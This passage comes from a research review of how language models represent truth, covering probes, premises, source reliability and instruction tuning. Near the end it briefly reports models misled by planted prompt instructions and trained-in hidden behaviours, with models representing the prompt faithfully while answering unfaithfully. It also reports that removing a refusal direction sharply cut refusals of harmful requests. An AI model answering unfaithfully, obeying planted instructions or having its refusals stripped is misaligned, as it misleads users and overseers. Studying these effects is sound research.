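This is 0.69 when half of the examples are correct, but only 0.056 when 99% are, as in the main experiments. The first pair is also much stronger evidence here than in the calculation above. With 512 attributes, a random draw is almost never correct, so one mismatch makes it almost certain that the second attribute will be random too.

The model learned the two skills one after the other. It memorised the pairs within about 1,000 batches of training, and then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first pair was wrong. A linear probe could not distinguish correct examples from random ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model's predictions of the correct attribute became less certain after a wrong first pair. This order makes sense because the model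 has to learn the correct pairs before it can detect a wrong one.

To see where the direction comes from, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which each position takes an equal average of the tokens so far. It works roughly as follows:

1. The subject "France" contributes "minus France, plus Paris", so it brings in its correct attribute and subtracts itself.
2. The attribute contributes the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. "Paris" gives "plus France, minus Paris", and "Rome" gives "plus Italy, minus Rome".
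3. In "France Paris" everything cancels. In "France Rome" four terms remain: minus France, plus Paris, plus Italy and minus Rome.
4. The model then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length, a standard step called layer normalisation. A mismatch makes the vector longer, so rescaling shrinks the rest of it more.

Suppose the vector also has two parts of size 1, one for the current token and one for its position in the text. After "France Paris" the vector's length is √2, so rescaling reduces the position part to 0.71. After "France Rome" the average halves the four leftover terms, which together add 1 to the squared length. The length is then √3, so rescaling reduces the position part to 0.58. A threshold at 0.64 separates the two cases. The position part is 1 in both cases before rescaling, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate them at that stage.

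The same step adjusts the model's confidence. After a correct pair, the second subject's attribute is the strongest candidate for the next word. After "France Rome", the leftover "Paris" is an equally strong candidate, so the prediction is less certain. The mechanism compares the text with a stored association and does not weigh evidence about France. "True" here means matching the attribute that the training text usually gave.

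### Checks on larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained transformers with two to nine layers on short factual sentences in English. The models again memorised first and developed a truth direction later. The researchers had built the clustering into this data too, by pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary text has the same effect.

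In one experiment, Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, completed sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations in one middle layer in the direction from the average false sentence to the average true one made the correct answer more probable again. Both results fit the argument that next-token prediction rewards tracking truth because false statements cluster in text, but neither shows that the model learned this behaviour from those clusters.

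They also followed Pythia-6.9B, an open base model, through its training. Each prompt was a series of four factual statements, and the first three were either all true or all false.

| Training step | Last statement completed correctly | Probe score, true or false context | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
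| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The probe score is the probability that the probe ranks a random true context above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Recall and the probe score rise together here, unlike in the one-layer model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model's training data introduces new facts throughout training. They found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The one-layer model therefore shows that prediction alone can produce a truth direction, but large models probably produce theirs differently.

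### Tracking the source instead

In the calculation, knowing the source helps the predictor. If a byline revealed whether the source was reliable, the average loss on the next statement would fall from 0.47 to 0.28, over twice the reduction from checking the first statement. Checking the first statement as well would then reduce the loss no further, because its truth matters only as evidence about the source. If the style of a page identified the source correctly nine times out of ten, checking the first statement would reduce the loss by only a further 0.025.

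Ordinary training can teach a model to use such clues. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions of invented aliases for famous people, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one marking definitions that agreed with the answers and the other marking definitions that contradicted them. When the model then trained on new definitions alone, it absorbed more from those with the reliable string. The differences were small, and in one test the model did even better with a string it had never seen. But the strings were meaningless, so the model could only have learned which one was reliable from whether the definitions agreed with other text.

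Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style, and that a model groups them into a truthful "persona". The grouping matters because no single source is right about everything, so a general notion of truth has to link sources that are right about different things. They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, with questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe applied to the question alone predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%. Since the answer did not exist yet, the probe probably detected the question's style or its false assumptions.

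Training Alpaca on truthful answers raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia didn't help. This looks like a switch from one persona to another, but Joshi and colleagues note that many of the questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often correct. On a second set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error.

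Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on equations from artificial sources. Each operator had two meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to call true. When some sources used the true meaning for nearly every operator and others nearly always used the false one, the models extended a source's habit to operators they had not seen that source use. When each source was truthful about a different set of operators, the models showed no such consistent pattern. The models learned to group sources, but because the true meanings were chosen at random, "true" was only a label for one group's habits, and the models could not have learned from the data which group was right. Joshi and colleagues accept that the features behind a persona in real models might be superficial too.

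The best reply is that a model needs to know more than who the source is to predict what it will write. The model may infer from style that a writer is careful, but it still needs to know the capital of France to predict which city the writer will name. In the equation experiment, probes recovered both the true and the false answer from the activations, whichever source the prompt named. For the most truthful source, they recovered the true answer in 100% of cases and the false one in 79%, compared with 46% and 24% for unrelated answers. The model apparently computed both answers and used the source to choose between them.

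Careful writers usually tell the truth, so a model can predict their text better if it represents which continuations are true. It gains less from judging statements already in the prompt, because this helps mostly when the style of the text gives little information about its source, as in a bare list of claims.

### Facts that the model has never met

The clustering argument by itself doesn't apply to the Lorn bridge. The one-layer model registers a statement as false when it conflicts with a stored association, and the model has no associations for an invented bridge. If a predictor can't judge the first statement on a page, it can only assign a probability of 0.82 to the second.

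Nearby claims about familiar facts can help a little in judging whether an unfamiliar statement is true. If a page first claims that Lyon is the capital of France, the probability that its next statement is true falls to 0.44, even if that statement is about the Lorn bridge. But this barely improves later predictions about the bridge, because a writer who believes that it opened in 1931 will keep writing as if it did, whether or not the belief is correct.

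Training also rewards following what the text itself claims. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues compare the process that turns events into training text to a camera pointed at the world. People write in response to their surroundings, so a good predictor needs some model of those surroundings, of the writer and of how text ends up in the training data. They offer this as a way to think about language models, not as an established finding. On their account, the model observes that the prompt's words exist, not the fact they describe, and has to infer what situation would have produced them.

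A predictor given the words "The following is not true: the Lorn bridge opened in 1931" should infer that the writer denies the date and expect sentences that fit the denial, such as a different date or an explanation of the mistake. None of this requires stored knowledge about the bridge. Training here rewards tracking what is true according to the text, which the clustering argument doesn't cover.

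The labels in MAVEN-Fact suit this purpose because they record what a text affirms or denies. They also suggest why a model might track this badly. Of 112,276 events, the texts presented about 94% as having certainly happened and about 2% as having certainly not happened. A model that treated every event in a text as real would therefore seldom be wrong, and a model could often identify the exceptions from "not" or "never" without keeping a lasting record of what is true in the text.

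### Falsehoods that many sources repeat

Reliable sources also repeat some falsehoods. Suppose 60% of the reliable sources in the calculation and 70% of the unreliable ones would repeat a popular myth. A page that states the myth then comes from a reliable source with probability 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.14) = 0.77, and its next statement is true with probability 0.80, barely below the average of 0.82 across all pages. Recognising the myth as false therefore barely improves the predictor's guesses about what follows.

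Other falsehoods form whole systems. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and to every error his generator could have made, then measured the correct solution's share. A model that only copied how often each solution appeared would score 50%. A model with 86 million weights scored 59.0% when the errors were random, but 48.8% when they all followed the same false rule, or 49.3% when the solutions were also equally long. Models with up to 3.08 billion weights showed a similar contrast.

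When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. The exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem, where the models preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of pairs. Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for this. He also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs with names swapped consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Those models preferred the original paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs, so they did not filter out the consistent substitution either. All of his models are far smaller than commercial ones, but the results suggest that the one-layer model's result depends partly on its errors being random. If every false source said that Rome was the capital of France, a model could learn that pairing as well as it learns the correct one.

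When falsehoods are consistent, a model still benefits from distinguishing the false system from the true one, because knowing which one a page follows helps to predict the rest of it. But prediction gives it no reason to treat either system as true, apart from how common each is and how well it fits with other text. A probe might find a direction that separates the two, and the researcher's labels would determine which end to call "true". When Krestnikov added steps that check a solution, the models favoured correct solutions over consistent errors, but he measured this only by comparing pairs of solutions, a method he found can be misleading.

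Even where next-token prediction rewards tracking truth, a model doesn't steadily learn to do it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved copies of the base model OLMo 3 from different points in its training. The prompts labelled obvious claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", as true or false. They then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges claims by whether they sound true does badly on these.

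Accuracy on the truth test repeatedly rose and fell during training, even though the model's loss and its scores on standard tests looked stable. In an arithmetic test from the same study, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% within about 40 billion tokens of training. Larger models followed the underlying task more often, but they also switched back and forth. The truth test measured the models' answers, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that their activations had stopped separating true claims from false ones. But a result from a single checkpoint may depend on exactly when the developers stopped training.

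## How earlier statements change the judgement of later ones

Prompts usually contain several statements, and whether one is true often depends on another. For example, the earlier statement "The Lorn bridge has a toll" (the premise) supports the later statement "Drivers pay to cross the Lorn bridge" (the conclusion). If a model's activations represent whether statements are true according to the prompt, how they represent the conclusion should depend on whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise.

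### Two ways to use a premise

A model could take a premise as true because the text asserts it, or it could go by its own estimate of whether the premise is true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, call the first kind of judgement conditional and the second marginal. Write $Q$ for the premise and $H$ for the conclusion. A conditional judgement of the conclusion is $P(H \mid Q)$ when the text affirms the premise and $P(H \mid \text{not } Q)$ when the text denies it. A marginal judgement is the same in both cases:

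$$P(Q)\,P(H \mid Q) + P(\text{not } Q)\,P(H \mid \text{not } Q).$$

In one of their examples, the premise is that December falls in New York's winter, and the conclusion is that New York's days are shortest in December. Suppose the conclusion has a probability of 0.95 if the premise is true and 0.05 if it is false, and a model's stored knowledge gives the premise a probability of 0.98. The marginal judgement is then 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.93, even if the text says that the premise is false. The Lorn toll example uses the same two conditional probabilities but gives the premise a probability of 0.5, since the model has no stored knowledge of the bridge.

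Schouten and colleagues also allow for judgements that give the text's assertion some weight but not full trust. In the last row of the table, the assertion counts as evidence from a source that is right nine times out of ten.

| How the model uses the premise | New York, affirmed | New York, denied | Lorn toll, affirmed | Lorn toll, denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the text at its word | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
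| Uses only its own estimate | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Treats the text as evidence | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

An experimenter can tell all three methods apart with a prompt that denies a familiar truth, but learns almost nothing about which one a model uses from a prompt that affirms it. A model that used only its own estimate would get no information about the invented toll from the prompt, so a model that answers questions about the toll better than chance must be using the text to some extent.

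For a perfectly consistent reasoner, the sum in the marginal formula equals the probability of the conclusion with no premise in the prompt, so the premise would make no difference. A real model's judgement might still change, because mentioning the premise could lead the model to use a fact it would not otherwise have used.

### Affirmed, denied and irrelevant premises

Schouten and colleagues tested two base models, Llama 2 with 7 and with 13 billion weights, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning. These models are old, dating from 2023 and early 2024. The researchers used two datasets:

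- **Science questions**, from a dataset called EntailmentBank. The conclusion says that a particular answer to a school science question is correct or incorrect, and the premises are facts that bear on the answer. The model may have learned both in training.
- **Pictures**, from a dataset called SNLI. Premise and conclusion describe a picture that the model can't see. For example, the premise says that four children are playing in water, and the conclusion says that the children are wet.

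The researchers quoted each premise in the prompt and then called it "correct" or "incorrect". For comparison, they also ran prompts with no premise, a scrambled premise or an irrelevant one. To scramble a premise, they replaced its letters with random ones, as in "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk". For the pictures, the irrelevant premises described a different picture. For the science questions, they were facts that looked relevant but that EntailmentBank's annotators had not selected as support for the answer.

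The researchers also put "correct" or "incorrect" after each conclusion, and the probe used the vector at the full stop after that word. Each conclusion appeared with both words, so a probe that only detected "incorrect" would be right about half the time. They trained probes by logistic regression, difference of means, contrast-consistent search and a new, more stable variant of that search, which searches for a plane across which the activations of a statement and its denial are mirror images. They trained one set of probes on prompts without premises and another on prompts with affirmed premises.

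To score the probes, write $p_0$ for the probability that a probe gives a conclusion without a premise, and $p_+$, $p_-$, $p_s$ and $p_i$ for its probability after an affirmed, denied, scrambled or irrelevant premise. The premise effect is $PE = p_+ - p_0$. Four error scores compare other changes with this effect:

$$E_1 = \frac{|p_s - p_0|}{|PE|}, \qquad E_2 = \frac{|p_i - p_0|}{|PE|},$$

$$E_3 = \max\left(\frac{p_- - p_0}{PE},\, 0\right), \qquad E_4 = \frac{|p_- - p_+|}{|PE|}.$$

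$E_1$ and $E_2$ should be 0, since neither gibberish nor an irrelevant fact bears on the conclusion. $E_3$ is above 0 when denying a premise moves the probe in the same direction as affirming it, which is an error if the model treats the text as true. $E_4$ is above 0 when affirming and denying the premise give different results, which is an error if the model uses only its own estimate. $E_3$ and $E_4$ add up to at least 1, so no probe can score low on both. The table shows this for a conclusion that the premise supports, with $p_0 = 0.5$ and $p_+ = 0.8$.

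| Probability after denied premise | $E_3$ | $E_4$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | Takes the text at its word |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | In between |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | Ignores the denial |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | 0.33 | Wrong on either account |

### What moved the probes

The next table gives results for the smaller Llama 2 model, using a logistic regression probe at the layer where it was most accurate. The middle columns show average probabilities for conclusions that the premises support or contradict.

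| Test data and probe training | Supported: affirmed / denied | Contradicted: affirmed / denied | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | $E_3$ | $E_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, trained without premises | 0.78 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Science, trained with premises | 0.92 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Pictures, trained without premises | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
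| Pictures, trained with premises | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.06 / 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the supported conclusions averaged 0.78 and the contradicted ones 0.24. The premises can't account for the whole gap, because the supported conclusions give right answers to science questions and the contradicted ones give wrong answers. A model that had already learned the answers would separate the two groups without any premises. Schouten and colleagues report an average without premises only for the two groups combined (0.50), which doesn't show how far apart the groups were without them.

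Comparing affirmed with denied premises is fairer because the conclusions are the same in both cases. Denying the premises narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.54 to 0.18, so the activations at the end of the conclusion depend on what the text says about the premises. This dependence doesn't require instruction tuning, since the model is a base model. The low $E_3$ and high $E_4$ are also closer to what one would expect of a model that treats what the text says as true.

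The first two error scores are much less encouraging. Scrambled premises moved the probe 1.04 times as far as relevant ones, and irrelevant facts moved it 0.90 times as far. These scores ignore direction, so a probe can separate the two groups on average and still react as strongly to scrambled premises as to relevant ones. The relevant premises mostly moved it in the right direction, while the scrambled ones may have moved it in either direction. The same kind of probe did worse in the larger 13-billion-parameter model, scoring 1.80 for scrambled premises and 1.45 for irrelevant facts.

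Part of the problem is that these probes were trained without premises, so any extra text was new to them. Training them with affirmed premises roughly halved both scores for the smaller model. Some of the irrelevant science facts might also carry information, such as a fact about bark before a question about tree trunks. Neither explanation covers everything, since scrambled premises still had half the effect of real ones on the better-trained probe. When Schouten and colleagues used the model's output layer instead of a probe, the scores were again close to 1 (0.96 and 0.90).

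In the pictures data, denying a premise often had little effect or moved the score in the wrong direction. With the probe trained without premises, supported conclusions averaged 0.67 when the prompt affirmed the description of the picture and 0.75 when it denied it. This result deserves little weight, because one can often guess the label in SNLI from the wording of the conclusion, and a probe trained without premises on pictures that the model can't see has little else to learn from. But even with the probe trained with premises, the average fell only from 0.93 to 0.77 after a denial.

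The low $E_4$ for the pictures probably arises because the probe's reading reflects the description and only partly reflects the word "incorrect". A low $E_4$ would normally suggest that the model is using its own estimate of the premise, but here the model has no information about the pictures except the prompt. Word order may contribute, because the verdict comes after the description and so can't change the activations over it. The probe's training data also contained no denied premises, so nothing forced it to learn the difference a denial makes.

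### Changing a premise's activations

These results show that premises affect how a model represents conclusions, but not that the truth direction is involved. To test whether it is, Schouten and colleagues edited the activations of the premises in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The prompt still affirmed the premises, but in layers 8 to 14 the researchers shifted the vectors at the word "correct" and the following full stop along the truth direction, towards "false". They then measured where the conclusion fell along that direction.

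Supported conclusions became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as expected if the model now represented the premises as false. The largest change was about ten percentage points. Logistic regression gave a weaker effect than the difference of means, as it did when Marks and Tegmark intervened on single statements. Changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the text lowered the probability of supported conclusions by 23 to 28 points, as measured by probes trained with premises, each at its most accurate layer. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the direction accounts for some of the premise's influence and that much of it depends on other mechanisms.

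This is among the better evidence that a base model uses something like truth according to the text, because an accidental correlate of truth wouldn't usually push supported and contradicted conclusions in opposite directions. But the researchers measured the effect on the conclusion with the probe's own direction, not by asking the model a question. They also shifted the vectors at the verdict word, so the intervention might work by weakening the model's record that the text said "correct". That is not a great objection to a test of truth according to the text, because the verdict is what makes the premise true according to the text. It would matter if the same shift failed on premises that a prompt asserts without calling them correct.

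### From single statements to passages

Schouten and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kind of data. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes trained only on single factual statements, about topics such as cities and chemical symbols, also work on answers that depend on a passage in the prompt. They used the base model Llama-3.1-8B and three tasks: answering science questions with lettered options, answering yes-or-no questions, and telling accurate summaries of news articles from inaccurate ones.

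They report that the probes carried over to all three tasks, ranking right answers above wrong ones more often than chance. Adding answer options or worked examples to the prompt generally helped. The transfer suggests that a base model's activations have something in common when a statement fits the model's stored knowledge and when an answer fits a passage.

Bao and colleagues rightly distinguish answers that fit a passage from answers that are correct, but their prompts varied the worked examples, not the accuracy of the passage. If a science passage is accurate, the right answer is both true and supported by the passage, so a probe for either property would succeed. The news summaries are a better test, since the model is less likely to have already learned the details of an article. But the accurate and inaccurate summaries came from different collections, so they may also differ in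 style. A cleaner design would give the model a passage stating that Lyon is the capital of France and check how the probe scores "Lyon" as an answer.

In a test of general knowledge without passages, Bao and colleagues found, more surprisingly, that the probes performed almost identically whether all five worked examples in the prompt were correct or the last three were wrong. The probes seem to detect whether the final answer is right, regardless of the errors before it. Ravfogel and colleagues, by contrast, found that false sentences in the prompt made a similar model much less likely to complete the next one correctly. Both findings can be right, because Bao and colleagues read the activations at the thirteenth layer, well before the output. They cite earlier work in which false examples had little effect on early layers, so the model may represent the correct answer at the thirteenth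 layer and only later predict a wrong one to match the examples.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on plain statements works on negated ones, after Levinstein and Herrmann had found that it did not. The probe failed on all six topics with the 7-billion Llama 2 model, but worked on four with the 13-billion Llama 2 model and Llama-3.1-8B, and on five with the 70-billion Llama 3.1 model. Bao and colleagues conclude that the failures came from the weaker models, not the probes. They count any result better than chance as a success, which is a low standard, but the larger and newer models clearly did better. This affects how to read the results on premises, because the smaller Llama 2 model may have been a poor choice for studying denial. A newer model might register "incorrect" much more reliably.

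### How context changes the truth direction

If a probe works both with and without a passage, the truth direction must be partly the same in both cases. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how much of it stays the same in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion weights. For each statement, they wrote four prompts, which told the model to support or refute the statement, with or without a relevant passage. They saved the activations at the last token of each prompt.

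One of the two replies was true and the other false. The researchers subtracted the activation for the false reply from the activation for the true one and called the result a truth vector. Each statement has one truth vector without context, $v_0$, and one with context, $v_c$. The angle $\theta$ between them is given by

$$\cos \theta = \frac{v_c \cdot v_0}{\lVert v_c \rVert \, \lVert v_0 \rVert}.$$

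Suppose again that activations have only two numbers. If the truth vector is (3, −1) without context and (4, 2) with it, the dot product is 10 and the lengths are 3.16 and 4.47. The cosine is 0.71, so context has rotated the vector by 45 degrees. Context has also made the vector 1.41 times as long, so the true and false replies are further apart.

In the real models, the two truth vectors were close to perpendicular in the early layers. They came closer together in the middle layers, and were closest near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones. In later layers the angle usually stayed flat, although it grew again for some datasets, and it never reached zero. The vectors with context also tended to be longest, relative to those without, in the middle layers. In the final layer, the average ratio of their lengths ranged from 0.85 to 1.34 across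 models and datasets, with most values slightly above 1.

These measures distinguished relevant from random text, though unevenly, unlike the probes that reacted as much to gibberish as to real premises. Relevant text usually rotated the truth vector more than random text did in the two larger models, but mainly made the vector longer in the two smaller ones. Texts that contradicted what the model was likely to know had the most consistent effect. In the Llama model's final layer, they rotated the truth vector 13 to 22 degrees more than random text did. Texts that agreed with the model's likely knowledge rotated it at most 2.5 degrees more than random text, and in some comparisons less. Adarsh and colleagues caution that the conflicts in the dataset were designed for larger models, so the smaller ones may never have learned the facts in question.

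The design doesn't support reading the rotation as a change in what the model represents as true. The prompt specified which reply the model should give, so each truth vector also contains whatever distinguishes preparing to support a statement from preparing to refute it. Marks and Tegmark averaged over many statements to cancel out such differences, but Adarsh and colleagues computed an angle for each statement and then averaged the angles, which doesn't cancel them.

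An angle also doesn't show which way a judgement moved. A large rotation might occur both in a model that treats a conflicting text as true and in one that represents the conflict but treats the text as false. Adarsh and colleagues found no consistent relation between their measures and changes in the probability of "True" and "False" in the output, and they describe the study as correlational. Their results show that context reorganises the relevant activations, but not whether the model treats the context as true.

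### Reading facts about the prompt from activations

A truth direction gives one number for each statement. Another approach is to recover the facts themselves. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to read from a model's activations who lives where, who does which job and who likes which food. The model was Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the method should return one fact about Alice and one about Bob.

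For each category, such as countries, a probe checks each token's activation for every value in a fixed list and returns the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough. Finding the words this way is fairly easy, but working out that Laos goes with Alice and not with Bob is hard. Feng and colleagues build on earlier evidence that an activation is roughly the sum of two parts, one for the word and one that marks what it belongs with. The second part matches for "Alice" and "Laos", as it does for "Bob" and "Peru".

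To find these binding parts, the researchers did the following:

1. They moved the binding parts of the two names to their midpoint and did the same for the two countries. The model could then only guess who lived where, so the right country got a probability of about 0.5.
2. They calculated which small shifts to a name and a country, made together, would raise that probability again.
3. They used those shifts to define a score for how well any two activations match.
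4. They assigned each country, job and food to the name with the highest score.

Suppose the binding parts are (1, 0) for Alice, (0, 1) for Bob and (0.9, 0.1) for Laos. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.9 for Alice and Laos and 0.1 for Bob and Laos, so the method returns that Alice lives in Laos. Swapping the binding parts of the two names makes the model answer as if Alice and Bob had swapped countries, which shows that the match is more than a correlate. This approach therefore comes closer to the use test than most work on truth directions.

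Feng and colleagues built the probes from simple template sentences and tested them on short stories with the same facts, in English and Spanish. They scored the results by dividing the number of facts that appeared in both the probe's list and the correct list by the number that appeared in either. The probes scored within 10% of asking the model directly. The researchers had assigned the countries, jobs and foods at random, so the probes were recovering the content of the text rather than the model's stored knowledge.

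They then tested three situations where the model's answers departed from the text: instructions planted in the prompt to mislead the model, a hidden behaviour they had trained into it, and questions where gender stereotypes biased its answers. In all three, the probes matched the text better than the answers did. Feng and colleagues suggest that models often represent the prompt faithfully but then answer unfaithfully. The distinction between truth according to the text and the expected answer fits the result for planted instructions well, because the instructions change which reply the prompt calls for without changing the facts in the story.

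Step 4 of the method assigns every country that the probe detects to some name, and it cannot record when the text denies a connection. Given "Alice has never lived in Laos", it would still assign Laos to someone. This did not affect the study's results, because the passages asserted all their facts. The results show that the model keeps track of who goes with what, but it could do this without representing the resulting statement as true.

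Researchers have read described situations from activations since at least *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), which used the older models BART and T5. In one task, the text described the contents of several beakers and then changes to those contents. The researchers used a probe to look for each beaker's final contents in the activations over its first description. This can work in BART and T5 because their encoders let later text affect the activations over earlier text. In models such as Llama, information flows only forwards, so any correction has to appear in later vectors.

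It is doubtful that later vectors contain an up-to-date summary. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B with plain texts about objects in seven boxes whose contents changed. Probes on the final token could not recover the contents of all the boxes. A model without such a summary could still answer a question about one box by retrieving information from the relevant sentences when the question comes. For the Lorn toll, a failed probe at the end of the prompt therefore wouldn't show that the model had lost the information about whether the text affirmed the toll, because it might still be in earlier vectors.

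### Base and tuned models compared

The evidence for base models comes from the Llama 2 results on premises, Bao and colleagues' passages and the boxes. Adarsh and colleagues and Feng and colleagues tested only tuned models. Adarsh and colleagues did so because their task required the model to follow instructions. The probes for Alice and Bob don't require this, so their results might also hold for a base model, but the study didn't test one.

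Schouten and colleagues compared a base model and its tuned version directly, using OLMo 7B, the science questions and probes trained without premises. They plotted the ratio of $E_3$ to $E_4$ at each layer. In the later layers, the tuned model had more $E_4$ error relative to $E_3$ than the base model did, so its judgements of conclusions depended more on whether the prompt had affirmed or denied the premises. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

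The result is interesting, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one pair of old, small models, and a ratio of two errors can change when either error changes. Bao and colleagues also included tuned models in their test of negated statements and found that tuning made almost no difference. The base and tuned versions succeeded on the same number of topics at every size except 70 billion parameters, where the tuned version succeeded on six and the base version on five.

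A simpler explanation for the OLMo result is that the tuned model might only register the word "incorrect" more reliably, rather than give the text more weight. Either change would increase the difference between the effects of affirmed and denied premises. Running the same comparison on invented subjects would help distinguish them, because a model has no stored knowledge of those subjects for the text to override. If tuning improves only the reading of denials, the difference between the models should be about as large for the Lorn toll as for December in New York. If tuning makes a model put the text ahead of its stored knowledge, the difference should be larger for New York.

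## What instruction tuning changes and what it leaves in place

Instruction tuning could improve a model's reply to the Lorn prompt in three ways. The activations might begin to distinguish affirmed statements from denied ones. Or they might already do so, and later layers might begin to use the distinction more. Or the model might already have the information it needs to answer "No", and tuning might only make it answer the question instead of producing more quiz questions. In each case, the experimenter sees only that the tuned model answers "No" more often. The OLMo comparison doesn't show whether tuning improved how the model reads denials or how it uses them.

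### The truth direction before and after tuning

If tuning rebuilt a model's representation of truth, a probe trained on the base model should fail on the tuned one. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained one difference-of-means probe on the base model's activations and another on the tuned model's, using plain statements about five topics. They then tested both probes on the tuned model's activations for statements about a sixth topic. Each topic had 164 to 1,496 statements. The table gives both probes' accuracy in percent, along with the base probe's accuracy on the base model.

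| Test topic | Llama: base probe on base | Llama: tuned probe on tuned | Llama: base probe on tuned | Mistral: base probe on base | Mistral: tuned probe on tuned | Mistral: base probe on tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 91.1 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
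| Element symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 75.2 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 75.1 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

On statements about cities, the base probe classified the tuned Mistral model's activations with 95.82% accuracy, compared with 95.90% for the tuned model's own probe. The two probes' accuracies on a tuned model never differed by more than five percentage points, and the base probe did better in seven of the twelve comparisons. Results were similar for a version of Llama that had only supervised tuning.

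On statements about cities, the same base probe scored 81% on the base Llama model and 96% on the tuned one. Tuning may have moved the model's representations of true and false statements about cities further apart. It may also have shifted both groups relative to the probe's cutoff, which would raise accuracy without separating them better. On the other five topics, the probe's accuracy on Llama changed by less than four percentage points.

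Du and colleagues also shifted the tuned models' activations along each truth direction, to see whether this reversed their "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers. For false statements, write $P$ for the average of $p(\text{TRUE}) - p(\text{FALSE})$ before the shift and $\tilde{P}$ for the average after it. The effect is

$$\frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P}.$$

If a shift moves the average from −0.9 to 0.8, the effect is 1.7 / 1.9 = 0.89, and a complete reversal to "TRUE" would score 1. In the fully tuned Llama model, its own directions scored between 0.62 and 0.88, and the base model's directions scored between 0.66 and 0.90. In Mistral, the two sets of scores never differed by more than 0.02. So the tuned models still use the direction that the base models had, at least for this kind of answer. As with Marks and Tegmark's experiment, a direction that represents the expected answer could have the same effect.

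These similarities are more informative because the same method also found a large change in how models refuse harmful requests. The base Llama model refused 21% of them and the fully tuned one 98%. Adding the tuned model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. The base direction also had large effects in two other tests. It made the version with only supervised tuning refuse 85% of harmless requests. In a small Qwen model, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, which is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' description of that transfer as unsuccessful. But in the main comparison, tuning changed the refusal direction far more than the truth direction.

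Instruction tuning also partly changed how models represent facts. Like Marks and Tegmark, Du and colleagues replaced single vectors inside models as they processed prompts about false statements. The places where this changed the answer were almost the same in base and tuned models. When they moved vectors between models, those from a base model nearly always worked in its tuned version, but those from the tuned version often failed in the base model. The tuned models apparently kept the old representations and added new ones that the base models couldn't use.

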